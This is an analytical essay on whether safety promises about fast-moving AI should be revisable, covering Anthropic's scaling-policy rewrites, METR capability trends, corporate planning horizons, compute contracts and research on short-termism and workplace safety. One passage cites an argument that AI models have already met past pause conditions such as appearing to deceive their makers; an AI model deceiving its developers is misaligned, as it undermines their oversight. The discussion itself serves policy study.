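Some people who write safety policies argue that promises about fast-moving technology should be short-term and open to revision, because nobody knows enough to write a good one that lasts. A company that fixed its safety tests for ten years could not add tests for dangers that nobody had foreseen, and keeping that promise could do more harm than changing it. On this view, a changed promise is not always a failure caused by short planning horizons or weak enforcement.

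David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change its course but cannot yet see what harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is a reason to act early and to make early decisions easy to correct. A revisable promise lets its maker act now and still use some of what people learn later.

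Anthropic wrote its first safety framework in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026, when it announced the third version, models could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own (Anthropic, 2026).

### Planned adaptation

Regulators of slower technologies face the same problem. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, points out that cost-benefit analysis can at best fit a rule to the facts on the day the agency issues it. Knowledge then grows and equipment gets cheaper, but the agency has other priorities, and the firms it regulates may press it to leave the rule alone.

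McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that deliberately revisit their rules. They use "planned adaptation" only where an agency commits in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and someone systematically gathers new facts in time for the review. Of the 32 initiatives they examined, five qualified. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published studies of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

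The fullest example is the American limits on six common air pollutants. Since 1980 Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind each limit every five years. EPA scientists summarise the evidence, outside specialists check the summary, and only then do policy officials consider a change. Reviews have both tightened and relaxed limits. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for research to inform upcoming reviews. Early policy targeted visible black smoke, but studies showed that smaller particles were more closely linked to illness. The EPA therefore switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5, which it could not have done if the original limit had been permanent.

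The EPA often missed its review deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Agencies have understandable reasons to resist reviews. Firms are hard to hold to a rule that may soon disappear, changing course can look weak, and re-examining old rules costs money. McCray and colleagues found that planned adaptation generally came from outside the agency, usually from Congress. An AI company that writes and reviews its own policy has no outside body to require those reviews.

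A review clause like the EPA's leaves a rule in force until someone changes it, while a sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The choice matters most when nobody acts. Under a sunset clause, the limits on air pollution would have lapsed whenever the EPA was late with a review. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules that would do more harm if they stayed in force too long than if they expired.

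Reviews can follow events instead of a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and makes recommendations to regulators. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice.

### If-then commitments

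Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place, and promises to delay release or further development until they are.

His main example is a commitment that applies if a model could guide someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer must then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such help. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot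 do both should not release the model or even store it.

People who expect the danger next year and people who expect it in twenty years can agree to the same promise if it depends on what an AI system can do instead of on a date. But someone still has to decide which abilities matter, how to test for them and which protections are enough. Karnofsky called this work "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that many of the tests could look ill-conceived after another year or two. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough.

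He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities. Revisable promises were meant to let companies try out policies and revise them before regulators made the workable ones compulsory. If the regulation never comes, the companies alone will decide how to revise their promises.

### Why fixed thresholds age

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress mainly by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. In March 2025 the figure for the best models was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6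 months. At that rate task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the earlier rate.

METR's "time horizon" measures the length of tasks, not how far ahead a model or a company plans. METR (2026) stresses that it also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, because models usually finish much faster than people. The estimates for single models are rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at almost five hours, with a range from under two hours to more than twenty. The doubling time is more certain, since *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation.

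Suppose that in March 2025 a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could do a 40-hour task. Going from 50-minute tasks to 40-hour tasks takes about 5.6 doublings. The developer would have had 39 months to build the safeguards at the old pace and 20 at the new one.

A rule can also become looser without being edited if the technology it covers starts to change faster. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Over six months, task length grows 1.8-fold at the old pace and 3.2-fold at the new one, so the same interval now allows much more change between tests. The EPA's five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, since task length would grow roughly 100,000-fold in five years at the new pace. Reviews triggered by events, such as accident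 investigations, would suit AI better.

The trend could also slow. An early 2026 commentary, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If that happens, a rule written for tenfold growth would be stricter than intended.

Thresholds that describe an ability in words have a different weakness, which is that they are open to interpretation. Anthropic's policy has one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. In April 2026 the company had to clarify that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In early November it told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the evidence that it already had. Days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress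 it had observed.

### Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced the implied promise to pause unilaterally with public but non-binding safety goals, risk reports every three to six months, and recommendations for the whole industry. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), described the framework as "voluntary" and a "living document".

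Anthropic gave two main technical reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. The second reason was that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

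Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes another problem that could affect any rigid promise. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed these thresholds, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. The keep-or-break model leaves out this third possibility, that a firm misjudges whether the promise's conditions have been met. Larger penalties for breaking the promise increase the temptation to do so, unless someone outside the firm does the measuring.

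Karnofsky led the rewrite and works for the company, so he is not a neutral judge. He does credit the old policy with pushing many teams to make the models harder to trick into helping with weapons. He thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable.

### Can a promise be revisable and still be a promise?

The main objection is that a promise does little to bind a maker who can rewrite it. Other people rely on promises before they fall due, as the builders in Kydland and Prescott's example relied on the government to pay for levees. Lawmakers who held back from regulating because companies had promised restraint cannot get those years back when a company changes its policy. A company also has the most reason to look for flaws in a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

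One commenter on Karnofsky's post reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The commenter called the rewrite a broken promise, even though the policy's text had always allowed revision. Long before the rewrite, the commenter had told employees that they could not achieve protection against state-backed hackers, so that reason for revising the policy was not new.

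Karnofsky replies that the rewrite took a year of effort, so the company cannot simply revise its policy at any time. He wants people to judge each change on its merits. But the obstacles were internal to Anthropic, and the company could decide to overcome them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that nobody will follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

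*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* offers a way to notice when standards drift. It considers the commitments that people would have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI appeared to deceive its makers. It argues that models have since met several of these conditions, so companies should act as if they had made those promises. Defenders of revision can answer that people in 2020 knew less about what such behaviour would look like, but they need to show what they have learned since.

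### Five tests for telling learning from erosion

A revision can reflect new knowledge, or it can be a broken promise with an explanation attached. Five questions help to tell which:

1. Did the promiser set the rules for revision in advance? A fixed schedule or a stated trigger makes it harder to reopen a promise only when it becomes inconvenient.
2. Does the reason rest on new evidence about the danger or the remedy? A rival's new product is news too, but it only shows that keeping the promise has become more expensive.
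3. Have changes gone in both directions? Honest mistakes should leave some rules too weak as well as some too strict.
4. Did someone who does not gain from the change decide it?
5. Has the promiser listed every change, with the old wording next to the new? Many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody announced.

The EPA's reviews do well on most of these, although they were often late. Unlike AI companies, the EPA also has the advantage of revising limits that bind others.

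Anthropic's record is mixed. Its policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but Karnofsky chose to rewrite the policy before the company had to invoke that clause. The ambiguous biology results were new evidence, but he says the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery.

The changes have both tightened and loosened the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security had to withstand. Counting changes in each direction can mislead because dropping the promise to pause outweighs several small additions. It can also mislead because a policy that was deliberately strict at first would loosen more than it tightened, even if the company revised it in good faith.

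Anthropic does worst on who decides on changes to its policy. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, but this gave the Trust no power over the wording of the policy. Anthropic keeps a dated public list of policy versions and links to marked-up comparisons for several of them, but not for the February 2026 rewrite.

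### What the view predicts

If this view is right, revisions should follow evidence, such as an accident, an unexpected ability or a test that no longer distinguishes between models, and should tighten promises as well as loosen them. If the problem is weak enforcement, revisions should cluster when competitors gain ground. If the problem is short planning horizons, revisions should be more common where leaders expect to leave soon.

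The view would be weaker if firms or governments repeatedly loosened their promises shortly before keeping them would have required a sacrifice. Anthropic said that it wanted to restructure its policy before its models reached the higher levels. The timing of the rewrite fits careful planning, but it also fits an attempt to avoid being bound by its own rules. The best support for the view would be a company making a burdensome promise stricter while its rivals were pulling ahead, because both of the other explanations predict that it would loosen the promise.

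## Whether firms plan less far ahead when technology moves fast

The view that short horizons cause broken promises depends on firms planning less far ahead when their surroundings change quickly. Management researchers have tested this since at least 1980, and their findings conflict. Most studied turbulence in general, not just technological change.

### Surveys of planners

In the early studies, researchers surveyed managers about how many years their formal plans covered and how unstable their surroundings were, then checked whether the two were correlated. Lindsay and Rue surveyed American corporations and reported in 1980 that they found no correlation. Javidan also found none in a 1984 study of savings and loan associations, which are American lenders that take deposits and make home loans. The instability in that industry in the early 1980s came mainly from high interest rates and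 deregulation, not technology. Mortgages also run for decades, which may have given these managers reason to plan far ahead even in unstable conditions.

In a 1991 study of large companies that comes closer to the question about technology, Kukalis did find shorter plans where markets were unpredictable and innovation was frequent. But markets with many new products are usually hard to predict too, so a company in such a market may shorten its plan because it can't forecast demand, even if its technology is barely changing.

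Newkirk, Lederer and Johnson (2008), in *Rapid business and IT change*, measured the pace of business change separately from the pace of change in information technology (IT). They collected postal questionnaires from 161 executives in charge of companies' information systems, with several questions on each kind of change and a single question on how far ahead the executives planned new systems. The pace of IT change was not associated with how far ahead they planned. Executives whose business was changing faster planned further ahead, which surprised the researchers. Those who planned further ahead also planned more thoroughly, and more thorough planning was associated with a better match between a company's systems and its strategy. The researchers suggested that companies may not need to shorten their plans during rapid change.

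Their result is a good reason not to assume a link, but it doesn't rule one out. With 161 answers, a true correlation weaker than about 0.15 would fail the usual test of significance more often than not. Each executive answered only once, so the study can't show whether the pace of change affected planning or the reverse, and people who plan far ahead may notice more change in their business. These companies also bought the technology for use in their business, as an insurer buys computers, whereas an AI developer sells the fast-changing technology itself.

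Plan length may be a poor measure of how far ahead firms really plan. A company that has stopped believing in years three to five of its plan can keep the five-year format, and it would be recorded as unaffected by turbulence in all of these questionnaires.

### The oil majors

In a study published in 2003, Robert Grant examined strategic planning at eight of the world's largest oil companies through in-depth case studies. Most of their strategic plans covered four or five years, which was shorter than they had been a decade earlier. The companies still used scenarios, which are alternative accounts of how prices, politics and demand might develop, to think about the more distant future, but they committed no money or staff to these scenarios.

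Since the end of the 1970s, the plans had also come to focus more on goals and less on particular actions or spending. The divisions of each company did more of the planning, and head offices cut their planning staff. Grant found that the companies were using plans less to make big decisions and more to coordinate the divisions and check their performance.

The turbulence in Grant's study came from prices and politics rather than technology. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, more than doubled around 1979 and fell by about half in 1986, and governments in the producing countries took over many of the fields. Oil companies saw how badly forecasts could fail, but a company that has given up predicting the price can still hold on to a field for thirty years, because the oil remains there and the price can rise again. A computer chip does not become competitive again after a better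 chip has overtaken it. Fast technological change should therefore shorten the useful lives of assets in a way that swings in the oil price do not.

Grant's observations about planning probably carry over better. When forecasts kept failing, the companies shortened their budgeted plans and moved the distant future into scenarios that had no budget. Someone who read only the scenarios would have thought these companies were looking decades ahead. If a long-term promise appears only in such scenarios, nobody is assigned to carry it out.

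Turbulence may not be the only reason plans became shorter. Companies that were cutting head-office costs after the price fell in 1986 had fewer planners, and fewer planners write shorter plans. The evidence covers eight companies in one industry, with no calmer industry for comparison, so it cannot separate the two causes.

### What finance chiefs trust

Graham's surveys suggest that firms can plan reliably less far ahead than they used to. In 2018, American finance chiefs said they trusted their plans for about two years ahead, and recalled trusting them for about three years ahead in 2013. They also reported that the expected life of a new investment project had fallen by one to two years over the same period. Graham attributes both changes to technological and economic uncertainty. He calls the result a form of short-termism that comes from a limited ability to forecast, not only from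 bad governance or outside pressure. The label fits only firms that turn down good projects because they cannot forecast far enough ahead.

This is the most direct evidence that planning horizons have shortened, but the finance chiefs may have remembered 2013 as more predictable than it seemed at the time. The figures also do not separate the effects of technology from those of the economy, so they cannot show how much of the one-year drop is due to faster innovation.

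One finance chief told Graham that when a firm can reliably see only a short way ahead, it makes conservative decisions, because these leave it more options later. This is the real-options argument. Firms also use simple rules that favour quick returns. The most common is payback, which counts the years a project takes to earn back its cost and ignores later earnings. Graham found that small firms rely on payback far more than on methods that value all of a project's returns.

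Suppose two projects each cost 100. The first returns 60 a year for two years, and the second returns 30 a year for ten years. A firm that insists on payback within two years will accept the first and reject the second, which takes more than three years to earn back its cost. But at a 9% cost of capital, the first is worth about 6 more than it costs and the second about 93 more.

The risk of obsolescence would justify rejecting the ten-year project only if its returns had more than about a 14% chance each year of ending permanently. At that level of risk, the two-year project would lose money too. A firm in a fast-moving industry can have good reason to distrust its forecasts beyond two years and still do badly by using a rule that values all later returns at zero.

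### What directors report

Corporate directors more openly blame AI for shorter planning horizons. According to Corporate Board Member's *Shareholder Pressure, AI And Economic Volatility Erode Long-Term Planning, Survey Finds*, only 19% of public company directors said their boards do scenario planning based on five-year assumptions. The article describes companies that have shortened their plans from ten years to between three and five, and now struggle to keep even those. John Ritchie, a former technology finance chief who chairs the audit committee of a chip company, said that planning further ahead than that is very hard "given the rapid change in technology", and named AI as the main cause.

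Chief Executive Group ran the survey with the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which competes for listings from companies that want to manage for the long run. The exchange benefits if companies believe that ordinary markets are destroying long-term planning. The article gives no sample size or date, but it describes share deals from the first half of 2025 as past, so it appeared in the second half of that year or later.

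The 19% figure counts boards that run a particular exercise, and a company can have a five-year plan without its board running one. In the same survey, 71% of the directors said their boards hold dedicated sessions on long-horizon strategy. The article gives no earlier figure, so it can't show that the share has fallen.

In the survey, 86% of private companies hold executive sessions on long-horizon strategy, 15 percentage points more than public companies. Private companies face the same AI systems and tariffs, so some of the pressure on public companies probably comes from their shareholders. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because chief executives answered for the private companies, and three-quarters of them included a sale, a stock-market listing or a private equity deal in their long-term vision.

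One director in the survey pointed out that boards still have to look further ahead for some decisions. A technology investment can take more than three years to play out, and the board cannot judge it without knowing where the company is going.

### How long equipment lasts

The expected life of equipment is a check on how far ahead firms plan that doesn't rely on what managers say about the future. In a 2016 study of about 2,300 American manufacturers, Souder and colleagues put the average expected life of a firm's equipment at 12.8 years. It was 9.0 years for makers of precision instruments, 10.4 for electronics and 10.6 for industrial machinery (which includes computers), compared with 18.8 for metals and 21.5 for oil refining.

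Fast-moving industries seem to buy shorter-lived equipment, but so do some slow-moving ones. Clothing makers averaged 10.3 years and leather producers 10.2, about the same as electronics, though neither is usually considered a fast-moving industry. Because the figures are averages over 1991 to 2011, they show differences between industries but not what happened within an industry when its technology sped up.

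In these data, firms with longer-lived equipment had higher profits, though predicted returns barely differed among firms whose equipment life was five to fifteen years above their industry's average. Returns were lowest at firms with both short-lived equipment and impatient shareholders. The researchers judged shareholders' impatience by how often a company's shares changed hands. Among firms whose equipment life was ten years below their industry's average, those with impatient shareholders had predicted returns 2.6 percentage points lower than those with patient ones.

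The link between equipment life and profit weakened when Souder and colleagues averaged profits over more years. For a firm at its industry's average, one extra year of equipment life was associated with a return about 0.21 percentage points higher when averaged over two years, but only 0.04 points higher over five. They expected some weakening because firms keep buying new equipment that the original measure leaves out. But if long-lived equipment paid off mainly in its later years, the link should strengthen over a longer window. The weaker link leaves open the possibility that being profitable leads firms to buy longer-lasting equipment, rather than the reverse.

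### Anthropic's contracts to 2045

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show commitments that bind the company for a decade or more. If firms simply planned less far ahead when technology moves fast, AI developers would have some of the shortest horizons, because their technology is among the fastest-changing.

The 10 November 2026 version of Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, so about half of the total falls more than four years after the filing. Other published totals are lower because reporters counted different parts of the obligations.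 Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted at least $542 billion in the first version of the filing, including deals that last up to 20 years. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reached as much as $750 billion by adding leased chips.

Some of the contracts are more binding than others. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms from the first version. An amended version raised the minimum owed to Google from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

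| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after an unfixed serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
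| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft their minimums even if it uses less computing than it expected. The SpaceX deals have three-year terms, but either side can leave on the same notice, and by the middle of 2027 Anthropic could have left all of them after paying a fraction of the maximum. Their end dates therefore overstate Anthropic's planning horizon, because the deals bind the company for months.

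Anthropic's contracts extend much further ahead than its forecasts of its own needs. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. Its plans almost tripled in five months, so it does not have a reliable forecast for 2036.

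### Why sign for ten years without a ten-year forecast?

According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning growth should fall below it only about one time in ten.

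A firm that can forecast reliably only a short way ahead can still sign a long contract, because it needs to know only that demand in 2033, for example, will very probably be above some floor. That floor is reliable only if the forecast is well calibrated, and managers' ranges tend to be too narrow. Among the American finance chiefs Graham surveyed, 28% saw 2019 revenue fall below a level they had given only a one-in-ten chance of undershooting. If Anthropic's forecasters erred as much, a floor meant to fail one time in ten would fail more than one time in four. So far, Anthropic's errors have been in the other direction. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, and a year later it spent 55% of a much larger revenue, because revenue had grown faster than the costs it had committed to in advance.

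The terms also protect Anthropic from some of the risk of obsolescence. The minimums set how much the company must spend, not which chips it must use, so it can presumably move to newer chips as its suppliers install them. When Anthropic leases equipment more directly, it commits for less time. Forlini describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the computing from them for $125.2 billion over five years. That is close to the five or six years over which big cloud companies depreciate their servers.

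Anthropic's long contracts may reflect its suppliers' planning horizons as much as its own. A supplier that builds a data centre wants a customer committed for long enough to pay for it. Amazon and Google have also helped Anthropic plan further ahead by financing it. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions, and Amazon up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, according to Zinner. Few firms in other fast-moving industries have suppliers willing to invest in them on that scale, so Anthropic's contracts are a poor guide to how an ordinary company plans when its technology changes faster. Other AI developers may also have agreed to different terms.

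Anthropic's customers make much shorter commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums, which Herrera and Kahn interpret as an attempt to close the gap.

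Long contracts can create an urgent need for money now. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33.2 billion over the first nine months, or about $17 billion in the third quarter. Four quarters at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of purchase and lease payments due in the year after September. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A commitment that lasts until 2036 can therefore make a company more impatient this year, so it would be a mistake to read the contract's length as a sign of patience.

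### Horizons split by activity

The evidence fits a mixed picture better than a general shortening of planning horizons. If finance chiefs remember correctly, managers trust their forecasts over a shorter period than they used to. Formal plans have shortened in some industries and stayed the same length in others. Companies still make very long commitments when the asset takes years to build, when a competitor might otherwise get it, or when the supplier insists. The oil majors, for example, wrote four-year plans but ran fields for decades. Anthropic can sign with Amazon until 2036 and with SpaceX for a few months at a time, and the length of each contract seems to depend more on the terms the supplier offers than on how far ahead Anthropic's managers look.

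To show that fast technology caused such a split, researchers would need to follow the same firms through a burst of innovation and measure together their plans, equipment lives, contracts and how far ahead managers trust their forecasts. Each study here measured one or two of these, usually once. My best guess is that rapid change shortens the period over which managers trust their forecasts, has a weaker effect on written plans, and has no consistent effect on contracts.

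A safety promise could shorten along with the forecasts, or it could last as long as Anthropic's contract with Amazon. That contract lasts because Amazon can demand payment in court and because it specifies a sum of money. Anthropic's safety framework is a voluntary policy that nobody can enforce in court. And while $110 billion will mean roughly the same thing in 2036 as it does now, a threshold for dangerous abilities may be out of date within a year.

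Based on Kydland and Prescott's argument, the explanation would be a lack of enforcement, whereas defenders of revisable promises would blame the difficulty of writing a lasting threshold. A developer could test which explanation is right by promising to pay an outside body a fixed yearly sum for safety testing until 2036. Writing that promise would not require a forecast of what models will be able to do, so if the developer broke it, obsolete wording could not be the reason.

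## Whether pressure for quick results makes firms cut safety

Safety work costs money now, and most of its benefit is the harm it prevents. If pressure for quick results leads managers to sacrifice the long term, safety should be one of the easier things to cut. Researchers have argued for decades about whether listed companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, make this sacrifice. Most of that debate concerns investment and research. Fewer studies look at injuries, deaths and pollution, which bear more directly on whether an AI developer would keep its safety promises.

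### The dispute over short-termism

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives at 401 companies what their company might do if it were about to miss its quarterly earnings target. About 80% said it would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. The executives were also asked how likely a company whose capital costs 12% would be to start a project that returns 16% a year. On average, they put the chance at 80% if the company would still hit analysts' forecasts, and 59% if the project would make it miss by ten cents a share.

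In technology firms, 90% of executives said they would reduce such spending, compared with 79% elsewhere. The figure for private companies was 86%, so the stock market can't be the only source of the pressure. The survey included fewer than 50 private companies, and the difference between them and the listed ones may be chance. Only about a tenth of the executives approached replied, and they described what they would do, not what they had done. The survey had no questions about safety, although some maintenance is safety work.

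*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compares the actual investment of listed American companies with that of private ones of similar size in the same industry. Each year the private companies added fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, worth 6.8% of their total assets, while the listed ones added 3.7%. Private companies' investment also responded about four times as strongly to sales growth. There was no such difference in industries where share prices don't respond to earnings news, and it widened as share prices became more sensitive to that news, as one would expect if managers were protecting the share price.

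Companies that listed without raising new money invested less afterwards, which is some evidence that listing itself reduces investment. But most of the listed companies matched with private ones were small by stock-market standards, and the largest tenth of listed companies increased investment more in response to growth than the private companies did. The data also left out research and development.

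Using American tax returns, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues found in *Investment differences between public and private firms* (2021) that listed companies and similar private ones invested about equally in physical capital, but the listed ones spent roughly 50% more on research relative to their assets. Pressure over earnings narrowed that lead but did not remove it. In *The Long and Short of It* (2018), an earlier version of the work, they found that companies shifted their investment toward research after listing and away from it after going private. Investors in an AI developer are paying for research, so a listing could protect work on more capable models and still do nothing for safety.

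Budish, Roin and Williams studied projects that are slow by nature in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A company that wants approval for a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes many years if the patients would survive for years without the drug. One trial in men with advanced prostate cancer took three years, and another in men with early-stage disease took eighteen. Between 1973 and 2011 there were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread through the body, just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, and only about 500 for prevention.

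For the cancers where regulators accept a quicker sign of success than survival, Budish and colleagues found no shortage of trials in longer-lived patients. This is good evidence that the delay itself discourages investment, rather than a lack of scientific openings in early-stage cancers. They estimated that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of such delays. They could not say how much of this loss comes from short-termism, because patents also discourage slow projects. A patent lasts 20 years and companies often file it at discovery, so a drug that takes 18 years to test may have only two years of protection left when it goes on sale.

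Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that short-termism does much damage. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he noted that critics had been complaining about it since about 1980. If firms had neglected the future for that long, their profits should have suffered by the time he wrote, yet American corporate profits were near record highs.

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that short-termism exists but thinks it is small. In Project Syndicate's *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?* he points out that although 78% of the executives in the 2005 survey would give up some value for smoother earnings, only 2% would make a large sacrifice. American companies' research spending has also grown faster than the economy. Carlos Ceppas Lynch, a finance researcher, reports in CFA Institute's *Corporate Myopia*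 (2025) that companies in Britain and Europe did not spend more on equipment or research after regulators stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014. Ceppas Lynch thinks executives' one-year pay cycles matter more than quarterly reports.

Roe's other argument matters more for safety. It distinguishes companies that give up a larger profit in ten years for a smaller one today from companies that leave others to bear the harm they cause. A company that dumps waste in a river and expects never to pay for the damage loses no long-run profit, so a more patient company would dump the waste too. Roe concludes that taxing pollution would help and that lengthening executives' horizons would do little.

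This also limits what Kaplan's evidence can show about safety. High profits are evidence that companies have not harmed themselves badly, but a company can stay very profitable while its risks fall on other people.

Researchers have not settled whether pressure for quick results makes firms cut safety. Wiersema and colleagues conclude in a literature review that there is "only a fragmented understanding" of what drives short-termism and what it leads to. They attribute this to the difficulty of measuring short-termism and the many different outcomes researchers have studied.

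### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

The closest study of earnings pressure and safety is *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017), which links 2002–2011 injury records from American workplaces to companies' accounts and analysts' forecasts. It focuses on companies that met or barely beat the forecast, because these are the most likely to have strained to do so. A company far ahead of its forecast has no need to cut anything, and one far behind can't close the gap by cutting.

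Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that only just met earnings expectations than at others. According to OHS Insider, a trade publication, about one worker in 24 was hurt each year at these companies, compared with one in 27 at others. MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), an article on the study for safety professionals, puts the increase at 5% to 15%, based on a sample of 868 firms.

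Injuries rose where workers were producing more and where companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes safety training and oversight. This fits the idea that managers were speeding up work and saving on safety to reach the forecast. But the study shows only an association. A company with a sudden rush of orders might reach its forecast and also injure more workers, even if no manager was thinking about the forecast.

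The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and among companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. Roe could fairly claim this as support, since companies were more careful where they paid for the harm. Caskey and Ozel instead suggest that managers overlook indirect, delayed costs, and that these arrangements make the costs harder to ignore. On either reading, making injuries expensive helps even if planning horizons stay the same.

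The analysts who set targets for firms may also protect workers, because they can ask about accidents. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, especially where their internal controls were weak, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. This too is an association.

*Managerial Short-Termism and Corporate Social Performance* (Smulowitz, Cossin and Lu, 2023), the annual-report study that IMD summarised, came closer to measuring managers' horizons directly because it used the language of annual reports and not financial distress. It linked short-term language to poorer social performance, a broad rating in which safety is at most one part. The link was weaker at companies with more analysts or more long-term institutional shareholders. The study cannot show that a short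 horizon caused the poor scores.

### Too little money, or too much business

Companies also cut safety because they are short of cash, which is easy to mistake for short-termism. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rise when companies take on more debt or their cash flow drops, and fall when cash flow improves. The study used several methods to separate cause from coincidence, so its evidence that money affects safety is stronger than most. It measured financial constraint, though, and a manager who expected to stay for thirty years might make the same cuts to avoid missing a loan payment.

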